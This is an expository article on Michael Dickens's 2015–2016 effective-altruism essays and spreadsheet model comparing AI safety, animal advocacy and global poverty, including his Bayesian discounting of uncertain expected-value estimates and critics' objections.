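# Michael Dickens's early cause prioritization models and their treatment of AI risk

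## Preventing extinction or spreading concern for animals: the choice in 2015

Michael Dickens is an independent researcher and donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping that do the most good per dollar. In 2015 and 2016, first in essays and then in a spreadsheet model, Dickens tried to work out whether donations would do the most good in AI safety (work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe), animal advocacy or global poverty relief. In the essays, Dickens ranked preventing human extinction slightly ahead of spreading concern for animals. The 2016 spreadsheet reversed that order, but by 2024 Dickens ranked AI risk first.

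Effective altruists use the term cause prioritization for this kind of comparison, which weighs whole problem areas, such as malaria or AI risk, by how much good an extra dollar does in each. This is harder than choosing between two malaria charities because the donor has to compare a child's life with, say, a tiny change in the odds that humanity survives, and no trial can measure such a change.

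Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently rules out a very good future. Beckstead, Singer and Wage, three writers in the movement, held that the worst part of such an event would be that later generations never lived, even though billions of people might die in it. Values spreading is another way to try to influence the distant future. Campaigners try to change what people care about now, for example by spreading concern for animals, in the hope that the change lasts.

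### The premises

Dickens was a hedonistic utilitarian. On this view, pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, no matter who feels them. In *My Cause Selection* (2015), Dickens concluded that animals matter morally, as would a computer simulation that could feel. Dickens thought that chickens, pigs and probably fish feel pain, and that insects are less likely to. People and animals in the far future count as much as those alive today, except for a discount for the chance that they never exist. The best possible outcome is a universe full of beings who feel as much joy as possible. Such a universe would be made of what is commonly called hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible.

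This leads to the claim that almost all value lies in the far future, since far more beings could live then than live now. On this basis, Dickens passed over the poverty charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell because their effects looked small next to those of preventing a catastrophe, and he said the same of charities that promote vegetarianism. He kept the Against Malaria Foundation as a fallback in case no speculative charity had good enough evidence.

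Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, accepted that the case was strong for a utilitarian who simply adds up welfare, but thought it much weaker for anyone who gives some weight to other moral views. He noted that GiveWell staff had sometimes asked whether a decision would still stand if the whole future of civilization mattered only five or ten times as much as one century of the present world. Dickens found the rival moral views too implausible to give them any weight, though Shulman's doubts seemed a reason to be less confident in utilitarianism.

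Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist, had also raised a practical objection. He said that people succeed when they can see whether their efforts work, and that nobody working on AI risk could see this. A group might prove the wrong theorems for years while seeming to make progress. Dickens granted that the evidence for AI risk work would always be weaker than for cash transfers or malaria nets, and proposed to look for indirect signs, such as competent leadership and success at short-term goals.

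### Tomasik's case for changing values

A donor who accepts these premises can try to make it more likely that there is a future at all, or to make that future better. Until 2015 Dickens favored the second approach. In 2014 Dickens gave the entire year's donation budget to The Humane League, which campaigns against factory farming, on the theory that animal advocacy also shifts values in the long run.

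The best-known argument for this order of priorities came from Brian Tomasik, who published it on the website Reducing Suffering. Suppose N people compete to decide what the future looks like, and U of them want hedonium (Tomasik's word is utilitronium). Let P be the chance that humanity survives and colonizes space. Count a universe full of hedonium as worth 1 and any other universe as worth roughly 0. If each competitor has an equal shot at deciding, the expected value of the future to a hedonium supporter is

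P × U/N.

Because this is a product, a 1 percent rise in P does as much good as a 1 percent rise in U, so the better target is whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik guessed that a multimillion-dollar organization working to prevent extinction would raise P by 0.1 percent at best. An organization of that size promoting hedonium might well increase the number of supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent, since there are so few to start with. If there were a thousand, for example, a 1 percent increase would take only ten more.

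Ordinary futures may also have value. If that value is E, the advantage of values spreading is divided by 1 + E ÷ (U/N). With one supporter per 100,000 people and E at one ten-thousandth, the divisor is 11. Values spreading would still be better than extinction work if supporters were a thousand times easier to add in percentage terms, as Tomasik thought possible.

### Why Dickens put extinction first

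Dickens (2015), in *On Values Spreading*, found no obvious flaw in the algebra but gave it little credence, because every input came from intuition. The algebra also fits animal advocacy badly, because it favors spreading values that few people hold, and concern for animals is not rare. In Tomasik's own example, where 50 million people out of 500 million already hold a view, 50,000 converts increase that number by only 0.1 percent, no better than the figure for extinction work. By this reasoning a donor should promote hedonium, and Dickens knew of nobody doing that.

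Another objection was that spreading values is often a zero-sum contest. If one person campaigns for a universe of tiny happy beings and another campaigns against it, their efforts cancel, and both would gain by cooperating on something else. Only someone very sure of being right should enter such a contest. Dickens claimed to have reflected on values more carefully than perhaps 99.9 percent of people, but that still leaves about seven million who have reflected as carefully, many of whom disagree. The objection did not apply to offering people good arguments. It applied only partly to advocacy for animals, because a chicken has interests but cannot campaign for them, so speaking up for it looks more like cooperation than imposing one's values on others. Tomasik has since added a note to his essay on Reducing Suffering, disowning it insofar as it encourages people to defect when they could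 cooperate. He credits his change of mind to Paul Christiano, whose *Against moral advocacy* was a reply to the essay.

A change in values also might not last. Christiano had estimated that winning over another tenth of the world would raise the value of the future by less than 1 percent through its effect on far-future values, and Dickens took this as a reason to divide the benefit by about ten. That lowers Tomasik's estimate from 1–10 percent to 0.1–1 percent, which still matches or exceeds the 0.1 percent for extinction work.

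The conclusion depended more on urgency. Dickens put the chance that civilization collapses within a hundred years at perhaps 20 percent. Unlike bad values, a collapse of the kind in question cannot be undone. Values also seemed to be improving without much help. Steven Pinker had argued that people have become less violent, and Peter Singer that the circle of beings they care about has widened, though others dispute Singer's evidence. Dickens expected better information to improve values further, and perhaps also technology that let a person feel what it is like to be a chicken. Survival would allow time for these changes, and people with very different values can agree to want it.

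The argument from urgency fails if somebody permanently sets the world's values in the near future, for instance by building a superintelligent AI that takes control and never changes its goals. Dickens thought extinction considerably more likely than a lasting regime of bad but survivable values. A commenter on the essay disagreed, writing that if the risk of extinction is 20 percent and human-level AI arrives this century, then humans stay in control in the other 80 percent of cases, and in most of those the AI will probably serve particular values or groups. Dickens replied that this seemed plausible and had not come up in many hours of thought and discussion. This was a large concession because the case for waiting on values depends on having time to improve them later.

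The evidence for values spreading was no stronger than the evidence for extinction work. Animal charities had trouble showing that they reduced meat consumption, let alone that people who ate less meat came to care more about animals and passed that concern on. One reviewer of *My Cause Selection* thought this too harsh, because polls can track people's values every year, whereas a catastrophe either happens or does not. But the reviewer admitted that a shift in next year's poll might have no predictable effect on the long term, and Dickens needed evidence of long-term effects.

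These arguments support little more than a preference. Dickens called the conclusion weak, and he had believed the opposite about a month before he started writing.

Most of the objections did not apply to AI-targeted values spreading, which means persuading AI researchers in particular to care about non-human minds. The audience is small, and if those researchers build an AI that keeps its goals, the values will last as long as the AI does. Dickens thought this might be the most effective thing anyone could do, but saw nobody doing it. Ten days later, in *Charities I Would Like to See*, Dickens (2015) called for an organization devoted to finding and carrying out such high-leverage work, and suggested geoengineering researchers as another possible audience.

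### Whether human survival is good for animals

Preventing extinction is worth funding only if the future will be good, and someone who gives animals equal weight cannot assume that it will be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes how settlers might bring wildlife to other planets or run simulations containing many copies of wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth.

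Dickens addressed this question in a separate essay, *Is Preventing Human Extinction Good?*, and summarized its conclusion in *My Cause Selection*, writing that humanity's effect on the far future could be negative for a few reasons, but that it has positive expected value and will probably turn out positive. These last two claims are separate, because a future that is good nine times out of ten could still be bad in expectation if the tenth case were terrible enough. Dickens concluded that human survival mattered more than reducing the suffering of wild animals over the medium term. Dickens was optimistic partly because people who survive long enough to spread through space might also re-engineer animals to be happy.

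Few others had examined the question publicly, and participants in a forum discussion titled *It's possible that preventing human extinction is net negative* complained that there was almost nothing to read on it. One of them expected factory farming to die out because meat is an inefficient way to store the sun's energy. Another answered that transplanted wildlife and simulated minds were the greater danger, and that people who love nature and see no problem in it would not prevent them. Under the assumptions of *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a later analysis that agreed with Dickens, nearly all the value or disvalue at stake comes from futures in which humans or their descendants colonize space. The answer therefore depends on what those colonists will care about, which makes the two causes Dickens was trying to rank hard to separate.

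### AI risk, and an AI that shares human values

Among the catastrophic risks, Dickens put AI first. A hostile AI might drive humanity extinct, and a well-designed one might bring about an astronomically good future that people could not reach without it. Preventing a pandemic has no comparable upside. It also mattered a good deal that AI safety was the only such field in which Dickens could find and judge charities that needed a small donor's money. In the comments, Dickens called biosecurity probably the bigger risk, though not by a huge margin, and thought geoengineering might be more tractable for larger donors.

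Dickens guessed that dangerous AI was at least two decades away. A solid theory of how to build safe AI would probably take longer than that to develop, so his estimate was no reason to wait.

Dickens worried that even a "safe" AI could be bad for animals. Most people give little weight to animals, and an AI that faithfully adopted current human values would do the same, with far more power to act on them. It might fill the universe with wild-animal suffering. Dickens thought this was less likely than not but still a serious danger, and so suspected that research on how agents with different goals can cooperate might be more valuable than research on encoding human values. The worry has since changed. A November 2026 post in Dickens's newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, is titled "An ASI that's bad for animal welfare is probably bad for humans, too" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

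In 2015 this concern affected Dickens's choice between two organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute. MIRI does mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. Dickens listed six signs of a good organization in this field, one of which was that its researchers care about animals. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, met this criterion. He told Dickens that building present human values into an AI would be a bad idea, partly because it might neglect non-human animals. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not think animals mattered morally. The Future of Life Institute had given AI researchers grants for a broader range of work, including some projects that tried to infer human values, an approach Dickens feared.

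A conversation with a director is weak evidence about where an institute's mathematical research will lead. Concern for animals was not the only reason for Dickens's choice. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, had added $1,186,000 to cover the remaining good proposals. Dickens reasoned that Open Philanthropy would give less if a small donor gave more. Soares thought MIRI could use up to $6 million, but hardly anyone outside MIRI cited its papers, and few respected AI researchers had endorsed it. One commenter saw little research record to judge by and doubted that MIRI's staff would do anything groundbreaking. Dickens answered that AI safety was so new that groundbreaking work probably did not require genius. The reply was that MIRI claimed to work on game theory, decision theory and mathematical logic, which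 are mature fields where average researchers have little reason to expect huge breakthroughs.

### A donation that paid either way

The three finalists were MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which researches the effectiveness of animal charities, and Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which persuades professional poker players to donate. In the essay, Dickens reported feeling "vaguely uncomfortable" about MIRI and warm toward ACE, and much later wrote of an emotional reluctance to fund existential risk work. Donating to REG was a way to avoid the choice, because it raised money for both.

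REG had raised $617,000 in its first four quarters. Dickens assumed expenses of $100,000, extrapolating from $52,318 in 2014, and then valued the money under two opposed views. He counted a dollar to MIRI as 1 and a dollar to anything else as some fraction of that if AI safety matters most, and a dollar to ACE as 1 if animals and values spreading matter most.

| Where the money went | Raised ($000) | AI-first weight | Weighted ($000) | Animal-first weight | Weighted ($000) |
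|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland, the foundation behind REG | 178 | 0.2 | 35.6 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| ACE | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 |
| Unconventional animal groups | 45 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| MIRI | 53 | 1 | 53.0 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| Other, mostly GiveWell's top charities | 216 | 0.1 | 21.6 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Total | 617 | | 156.2 | | 145.3 |

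Dividing by the $100,000 of expenses makes $10 given to REG worth about $16 given to MIRI on the AI-first view, or about $15 given to ACE on the animal-first view. On either view, a donor who could not decide between the causes would do more good by giving to REG than by giving directly. Dickens planned to give the year's entire donation budget to REG by the end of October 2015, although he had written two weeks earlier of directing the 2015 budget to ACE. In *Cause Selection Blogging Carnival Conclusion* on October 5, Dickens (2015) still named catastrophic risks as the most important cause to work on directly and REG as a strong opportunity for high-leverage fundraising.

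The margin was small. All of the MIRI money came in one quarter, and without it the AI-first total falls to $103,200, barely more than REG's expenses. If the money that went to GBS Switzerland had no value, the ratios drop to about 1.2 and 1.1. The figures are averages over REG's first year, but a new donor needs to know how much the next dollar will raise. Dickens expected diminishing returns eventually, though not soon for such a small group.

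The result also depends on the weights being close together. REG had raised only $53,000 for MIRI on $100,000 of expenses, so every $10 given to REG would get about $5 to MIRI. Someone who thought MIRI was a thousand times better than everything else on the list should therefore give to MIRI directly, and a donor who favored ACE as strongly should give directly to ACE. Dickens could imagine arguing for a thousandfold gap but chose not to rely on such an argument much, because arguments of that kind so often turn out wrong. Dickens set the weights with this caution in mind, but by intuition. After Shulman's comments, Dickens reconsidered the 0.1 for GiveWell's charities and thought about halving it, but couldn't say whether MIRI was ten or a hundred times better than malaria nets, since the two felt about the same.

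## How the 2016 model discounts uncertain estimates

In 2015, Dickens intuitively valued $1 to MIRI at about $5 to The Humane League or $10 to the Against Malaria Foundation. New estimates soon suggested that campaigns against cages for egg-laying hens did perhaps ten times as much good per dollar as the usual work of the top animal charities, and the evidence for them was firmer. By the old ratios, 50 cents to such a campaign would equal $1 to MIRI. Dickens did not believe that, but had no good way to tell which ratio was wrong.

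A naive estimate is the expected value that a donor calculates from an intervention's inputs before discounting for uncertainty. Comparing interventions by their naive estimates treats a wild guess as if it were as reliable as a measured result. Dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't fix this. Suppose one program buys a year of healthy life for $10 and another, on a much shakier calculation, buys a thousand such years for $1. The second looks 10,000 times better, and it still does after a cautious donor divides both estimates by ten.

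Dickens worked on discounting uncertain estimates in a series of posts, *Quantitative Models for Cause Selection*. The first, *Expected Value Estimates You Can (Maybe) Take Literally*, set out the idea with rough numbers. In the second, *On Priors* (2016), Dickens chose the starting assumptions. The third, *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), came with a spreadsheet that anyone could fill in.

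### Karnofsky's argument

The first title is a reply to GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), in which co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the underlying argument. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. The ratings site BeerAdvocate accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average, which was 3.66. Three real five-star reviews then raise a beer's rating to only about 3.97, while a hundred raise it to 4.88.

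Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to work out the equivalent. The donor starts with a prior, the spread of effectiveness they assume among comparable interventions before looking at any one of them. They then combine it with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise, to get the posterior. Dickens credited both men, but the remedy was older. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) also finds it in a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler on the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best among many noisy estimates to turn out worse than estimated.

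Dickens adopted the mathematics but not the accompanying advice. Karnofsky thought a formal adjustment was usually too hard to do well, because a formula leaves out most of what a person knows, and he preferred to state an intuition openly as an intuition. Amodei wrote in the comments that the derivation was meant to show how misleading raw estimates are, and that using it for precise calculation was much harder. Dickens thought intuition was decent for comparing malaria nets with cash transfers but had little basis for judging AI safety. He thought a model that agreed with intuition in the easy cases could help in the hard ones.

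### The calculation

The model's unit of value is the direct effect of a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The prior and the estimate are both log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that are uncertain by a multiplying factor, where the truth is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it. Dickens explained in the comments on *On Priors* that the spread is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm, so it is measured in orders of magnitude. With a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 3.2 of the median.

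For each input, users of the spreadsheet enter a low and a high figure that they think the true value has an 80 percent chance of falling between. A range from 10 to 1,000, for example, gives a spread of about 0.78.

Call the true value u and the estimate m. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible true value after seeing the estimate:

p(u | m) = p(u) × p(m | u) ÷ p(m)

Here p(u) is the prior and p(m | u) is the chance of getting the estimate m if the true value were u. The score is the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible values of u, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

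Dickens knew of no formula that gives this sum directly, and so computed it numerically up to values of about 10^75. The calculation divides the range into slices, and Dickens made each slice wider than the last by a constant factor. With the usual method of equal slices, a thousand slices would each be 10^72 wide, and nearly all the probability would fall in the first. In a test on a curve with a known answer, Dickens's method came within 0.1 percent of it.

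There is a closed form if the logarithm of the estimate varies around the logarithm of the true value. Let a be the base-10 logarithm of the prior's median and b that of the estimate, with spreads s₀ and s. Then

c = (a/s₀² + b/s²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

v = 1 ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

The posterior median is 10^c and the posterior mean is 10^c × e^(2.65v), where 2.65 is half the square of the natural logarithm of 10. The posterior's log-median, c, is the average of the log-medians of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance. This is Amodei's result applied to logarithms, an extension Karnofsky had mentioned in passing. Read literally, Dickens's write-up centers the logarithm of the estimate on u rather than on the logarithm of u, but that looks like a slip, because the published results fit the formula.

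Dickens published scores for GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation under three priors. The naive estimates are 1 unit for GiveDirectly and 11 units for the Against Malaria Foundation. The spreads used below, 0.2 and 0.27, are inferred from those scores.

| Prior median | Prior spread | GiveDirectly, formula | GiveDirectly, published | Malaria nets, formula | Malaria nets, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
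| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

With one inferred number per charity, the formula reproduces three results almost exactly. *On Priors* allows a stricter check because Dickens stated all the inputs there. For an estimate of 10^40 with a spread of 2, and a prior with median 1 and spread 0.5, the formula gives a posterior median of 225.39, which matches the essay.

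The formula would not have replaced all the numerical work, because preventing extinction affects future people, wild animals and much else, and the sum of several log-normal quantities has no simple formula. The spreadsheet adds these effects together before calculating a posterior. Entering them as separate estimates of one quantity would have counted each as fresh evidence and pulled the posterior further from the prior. Where some effects are good and others bad, Dickens treated them as independent and assumed that their total is also log-normal, which he acknowledged is not strictly true. Effects that call for different priors get separate posteriors, which the spreadsheet then adds together. Dickens was unsure whether adding the posteriors had a good philosophical justification.

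### How a larger estimate can score lower

Take two invented interventions and a prior with median 100 and spread 0.5. The first has an estimate of 10^12 units with a spread of 2, and the second has an estimate of 10^10 with a spread of 1.5. For the first,

c = (2/0.25 + 12/4) ÷ (1/0.25 + 1/4) = 11 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 2.59

which makes the posterior median about 390. The same steps give about 630 for the second. The posterior means, which the model uses as scores, are about 720 and 1,150. The first estimate is a hundred times larger, yet it ends up behind because it is less precise.

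The order depends on the prior. If its spread is 3 instead of 0.5, the medians become roughly 840 million and 250 million, and the larger estimate ranks first again. A wider prior makes enormous effects more plausible, so the model discounts large estimates less.

The first essay had a similar example with real charities. Dickens estimated the cage-free campaigns at 22,000 units and malaria nets at 11. With a spread of 1 on the prior, 1 on the campaign estimate and 0.5 on the nets estimate, the posteriors were 148 for the campaigns and 6.8 for the nets. Narrowing the prior's spread to 0.5 and widening the campaign estimate's to 1.5 lowered the campaigns to 2.7, below the nets at 3.3. Dickens thought these last settings were implausible.

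The discount is milder in one respect than the one Karnofsky described. Karnofsky considered a claim of size X whose error is also about X, on an ordinary rather than a logarithmic scale. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the claim's adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. In Dickens's model, a bigger claim with the same spread always scores higher, though the increase can be small. When the prior's spread is 0.5 and the estimate's is 2, the estimate gets one-seventeenth of the weight, so making it ten times larger raises the score by only about 15 percent.

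The spread of an estimate therefore matters more than its size, and the spread is largely a matter of judgment. Dickens first gave extinction-risk work a spread of 4, then cut it to 2 after realizing that the larger figure counted the same doubt twice, once in the estimate and again in the prior. For an estimate of 10^40 and a prior with median 1 and spread 0.5, this change raises the posterior median from about 4 to 225.

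### Where the prior came from

Dickens tried three ways of working out what shape the prior should have. Most interventions seem to do little and a few seem to do a great deal, which fits either a log-normal distribution or a Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail. Cost-effectiveness figures from the Disease Control Priorities Project looked somewhat log-normal, but the sample was small, covered only global health, and included only interventions that someone had thought worth evaluating. Dickens also reasoned that if an action's effects multiply as they spread through the world, the result should be roughly log-normal. He found none of this strong and preferred the log-normal only weakly.

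Dickens set the median at GiveDirectly because he thought about half the interventions he might be tempted to support were worse than cash transfers. He chose the spread by working backward from his intuitions. He would have traded $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation for perhaps $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly, and a spread of 0.5 gave answers that seemed sensible for malaria nets and animal campaigns. He admitted that this method begged the question a bit.

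*On Priors* reports the results that other priors would have given. These are some of the results, all for priors with a median of 1. A lower α means a fatter Pareto tail.

| Prior | Malaria nets (estimate 11, spread 0.3) | Animal campaigns (20,000, spread 0.8) | Extinction-risk work (10^40, spread 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, spread 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Log-normal, spread 1 | 9.0 | 419 | 10^8 |
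| Log-normal, spread 1.5 | 10.0 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9.4 × 10^16 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 7.7 | 186 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3.0 × 10^34 |

The log-normal rows match the formula for the posterior median, while the Pareto rows are means. Converting the first row to a mean would raise it from 225 to about 420, a small change compared with a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

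The gap is so large because the log-normal prior in the first row divides the estimate's exponent by 17, while a Pareto prior with α = 3 subtracts the same amount from the exponent however large the estimate is. At this spread, that amount is about 23, so an estimate of 10^50 would still be worth 10^27 under the Pareto prior.

The values in the malaria column barely change, and nobody's intuition about nets and cash is precise enough to distinguish 5.8 from 6.8. The cases Dickens used to set the prior therefore cannot determine how much the prior should discount the AI safety estimate. He rejected the Pareto prior because it implied that $1 to AI safety did as much good as about $94 quadrillion to GiveDirectly, counting only the direct effects of the cash. He found that unbelievable, though he conceded that this "isn't great reasoning."

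### Objections to the prior

Carl Shulman thought the rejection rested on an unstated claim about the world. If AI safety cannot be worth that much more than the direct effect of a cash transfer, then either the future will not be very big or nothing people do now can affect it. The same would be true of deflecting asteroids. According to Shulman, Karnofsky had avoided this implication by comparing charities with all their indirect effects included, since a vast future raises the value of nearly everything.

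Shulman's broader complaint was that the prior is fixed. A log-normal prior with median 100 and spread 0.5 gives an intervention less than a one in 10^57 chance of truly being worth more than 10^10 units. Evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, or that other stars have resources people could use, ought to raise that chance. In the model, such evidence can change only the estimate, which the prior still discounts as heavily as before. Shulman proposed a mixture of candidate distributions whose weights change with the evidence.

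Dickens called these important points and expected that a prior with 90 percent on the log-normal and 10 percent on the Pareto would give large estimates much more credence. With the extinction-risk figures in the table, an estimate as high as 10^40 is so much more likely under the Pareto with α = 3 than under the log-normal with spread 0.5 that the Pareto ends up with over 99.9 percent of the weight. The score is then about 10^17, close to what the Pareto alone would give.

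Shulman also objected that the model discounts only some kinds of evidence. Dickens had given causes different prior medians, for instance 1 for the global poor and 10 for factory-farmed animals, because people with power care less about animals, so easier ways to help them remain. This evidence of neglect avoids most of the discount because it enters through the prior. When the estimate has one-seventeenth of the weight, a tenfold rise in the prior median multiplies the score by 8.7, while a tenfold rise in the estimate multiplies it by 1.15. Someone else could favor lobbying and scientific research instead by giving them separate priors. Dickens admitted that the approach was "kinda wishy-washy" but knew of nothing better, and thought it was probably better than having no quantitative model.

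Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities, had made a related point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Ord found the log-normal a useful approximation for health programs but thought it was the wrong distribution for extreme cases. Some programs do net harm, which a log-normal cannot represent, and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness unlimited. Karnofsky considered the log-normal more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord did, and said that most of the argument did not depend on it.

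Another commenter on Dickens's model saw no use for a numerical prior. The commenter wrote that using one means taking the user's opinions as given and predicting whether a calculation will convince them, when they could simply look at the calculation and find out. The commenter also objected that a prior adds complexity and room for mistakes. This is partly right, since Dickens did choose the prior to fit existing opinions. But people are bad at making this kind of adjustment in their heads, and writing the numbers down lets others see which assumption most affects the answer, as Shulman's criticisms show.

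A later study measured part of what Dickens had to guess. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* used randomized trials in development economics to see how fast forecasts of a program's effects get worse over 1 to 20 years. The error grew gradually and roughly linearly. The researchers extended that trend and combined the forecasts with a prior centered on zero to calculate when a forecast benefit should count for only a tenth of its face value. The report's summary gives 561 years, but its body gives 1,600. The benefit would count for a hundredth of its face value after about 6,200 years on the first figure, or 18,000 on the second.

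These discounts seem mild compared with Dickens's, but they add up. If the same pattern held for a billion years, a constant yearly benefit over that time would be worth only about as much as one to three thousand undiscounted years of it. The pattern comes from twenty years of data, though, and the researchers warned that the results varied very widely when they let the error grow along a curve instead of a straight line. They also left out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, which may be the largest source of uncertainty in estimates about the far future.

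## How the 2016 model scored AI safety, animal advocacy and global poverty

For work that affects the far future, a naive estimate combines how much a dollar changes the odds of some outcome with how much that outcome is worth.

### What the far future was worth

The spreadsheet divided the far future into scenarios and gave each a probability and a level of welfare. The scenarios included emulations, which are human-like minds running on computers, and dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. Carl Shulman went through many of the entries for these scenarios in the comments on *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*.

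| Scenario | Probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Biological life fills the universe | 0.4 | 10^11 humans per star, a 0.3 chance of factory farming, a 0.4 chance of spreading wild-animal suffering |
| Emulations | 0.3 | Each is as well off as a wealthy human today, which counts as 1 |
| Civilization stays on Earth | 0.2 | |
| Hedonium | 0.05 | Worth 1,000 for the energy that one human brain uses |
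| Dolorium | 0.01 | As bad as hedonium is good |

If hedonium, dolorium and emulations would all use the same amount of energy, then for each human brain's worth of energy, hedonium adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to the expected value of the future, dolorium subtracts 10 and emulations add 0.3. Biological life adds even less because it captures only a tiny fraction of a star's output. Nearly all the expected value therefore came from hedonium, which Dickens considered 5 percent likely.

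### What a dollar to AI safety buys

Dickens adapted a formula from the Global Priorities Project, a research group in effective altruism:

value per dollar = (p × m × d × V) ÷ (n × c)

V is the value of the far future. The other inputs are listed below, each with the 80 percent range Dickens first guessed and the geometric midpoint of that range.

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance that AI causes human extinction | | 10% |
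| m: researchers the field gains for each one added | 0.5–3 | 1.2 |
| d: share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the research | 0.1–0.7 | 0.26 |
| n: AI safety researchers when human-level AI arrives | 200–10,000 | 1,400 |
| c: cost of a researcher | $70,000–$150,000 | $102,000 |

The factors other than V and c multiply to 2.3 × 10^-5. One more researcher would therefore have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of preventing extinction, and one more dollar would have about a 1 in 4.5 billion chance.

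The 10 percent came from a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center. The median answer was 5 percent. Dickens read twelve answers off a chart, dropped the one that was zero, and took the geometric mean of the rest, which was 6.5 percent. He rounded that up to 10 percent because he thought people were too optimistic. He called d probably the hardest input to estimate. Its range is a rough average of his own guess and an offhand guess by the researcher Daniel Filan.

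As a check, Dickens replaced m, d and n with the total amount of research needed, which he put at between a million and a billion hours. He estimated that everyone who had ever worked on AI had put in about 600 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, one researcher-year would then lower the risk by about 6 in a million, roughly a quarter of the first result. Dickens found the similarity reassuring, but both versions use the same 10 percent, and their other inputs are his own guesses about the same unknown.

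These were first attempts, and Dickens later revised the spreadsheet. In the published model, the estimate of how much work it would take to prevent unfriendly AI had a spread of 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the top of its 80 percent range was about 23,000 times the bottom.

### What a dollar to animal advocacy buys

To score animal advocacy, Dickens first assumed that a dollar spares animals between 5 and 50 years on factory farms, which then held about ten billion animals. He treated this as a proportional step toward ending factory farming, and asked how much ending it through advocacy would change what people care about in the far future.

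In the model, advocacy had a weaker effect on concern for less familiar beings. Dickens gave a 50 percent chance that people in the far future would care about farmed animals if advocacy ended factory farming. The same success would raise the chance that they cared about wild animals by 10 percentage points, and about suffering computer simulations by 1 point. The simulations still dominated the total because there could be so many of them.

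With these early inputs, the naive estimate for AI safety was about a million times the estimate for animal advocacy. The formula left out the possibility that advocacy makes hedonium more likely, and this turned out to matter more to the comparison than any other factor.

### The results

The scores in the original May 2016 version of *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* are multiples of the direct effect of giving to GiveDirectly. Dickens set the prior median at 100 for far-future effects and 10 for animal advocacy, and also reported the results with every prior median set to 1.

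| Intervention | Dickens's priors | All prior medians at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-targeted values spreading (wrong, see below) | 100,000 | 1,376 |
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 240 |
| AI safety research | 10,000 | 119 |
| GiveDirectly's far-future effects | about 1,000 | |

AI-targeted values spreading got the top score because of a mistake. On June 6, Dickens reported that a simple arithmetic error had thrown off its naive estimate by several orders of magnitude. With the original inputs and the error fixed, it scored a bit below AI safety. Until then, the result had seemed to confirm Dickens's 2015 hunch, and he had thought the next large donation might go to a group doing such work.

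The comparison between animal advocacy and AI safety still held after the correction. Dickens also noted that leafleting looked better than corporate campaigns when the model included far-future effects, because the campaigns seemed less likely to change people's values.

The GiveDirectly result surprised Dickens, who had mostly ignored the far-future effects of poverty charities. He took it as an answer to people who say that nobody knows enough about the far future to act on it. If they were right, he reasoned, the evidence would hardly move the score from the prior. But a log-normal prior with a median of 100 and a spread of 0.5 has a mean of 194, so a far-future intervention with no evidence at all already scores 194 times GiveDirectly's direct effect. Much of the result for cash transfers therefore came from the prior. His argument is stronger for AI safety, which still scored 119 when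 the prior's median was 1.

Dickens could not find a simple change that put global poverty ahead of AI safety. He tested poverty against animal charities more thoroughly, counting only direct effects. This table uses Animal Charity Evaluators' figures for The Humane League.

| Prior median | Prior spread | Malaria nets | The Humane League | Cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 17 |
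| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,107 |

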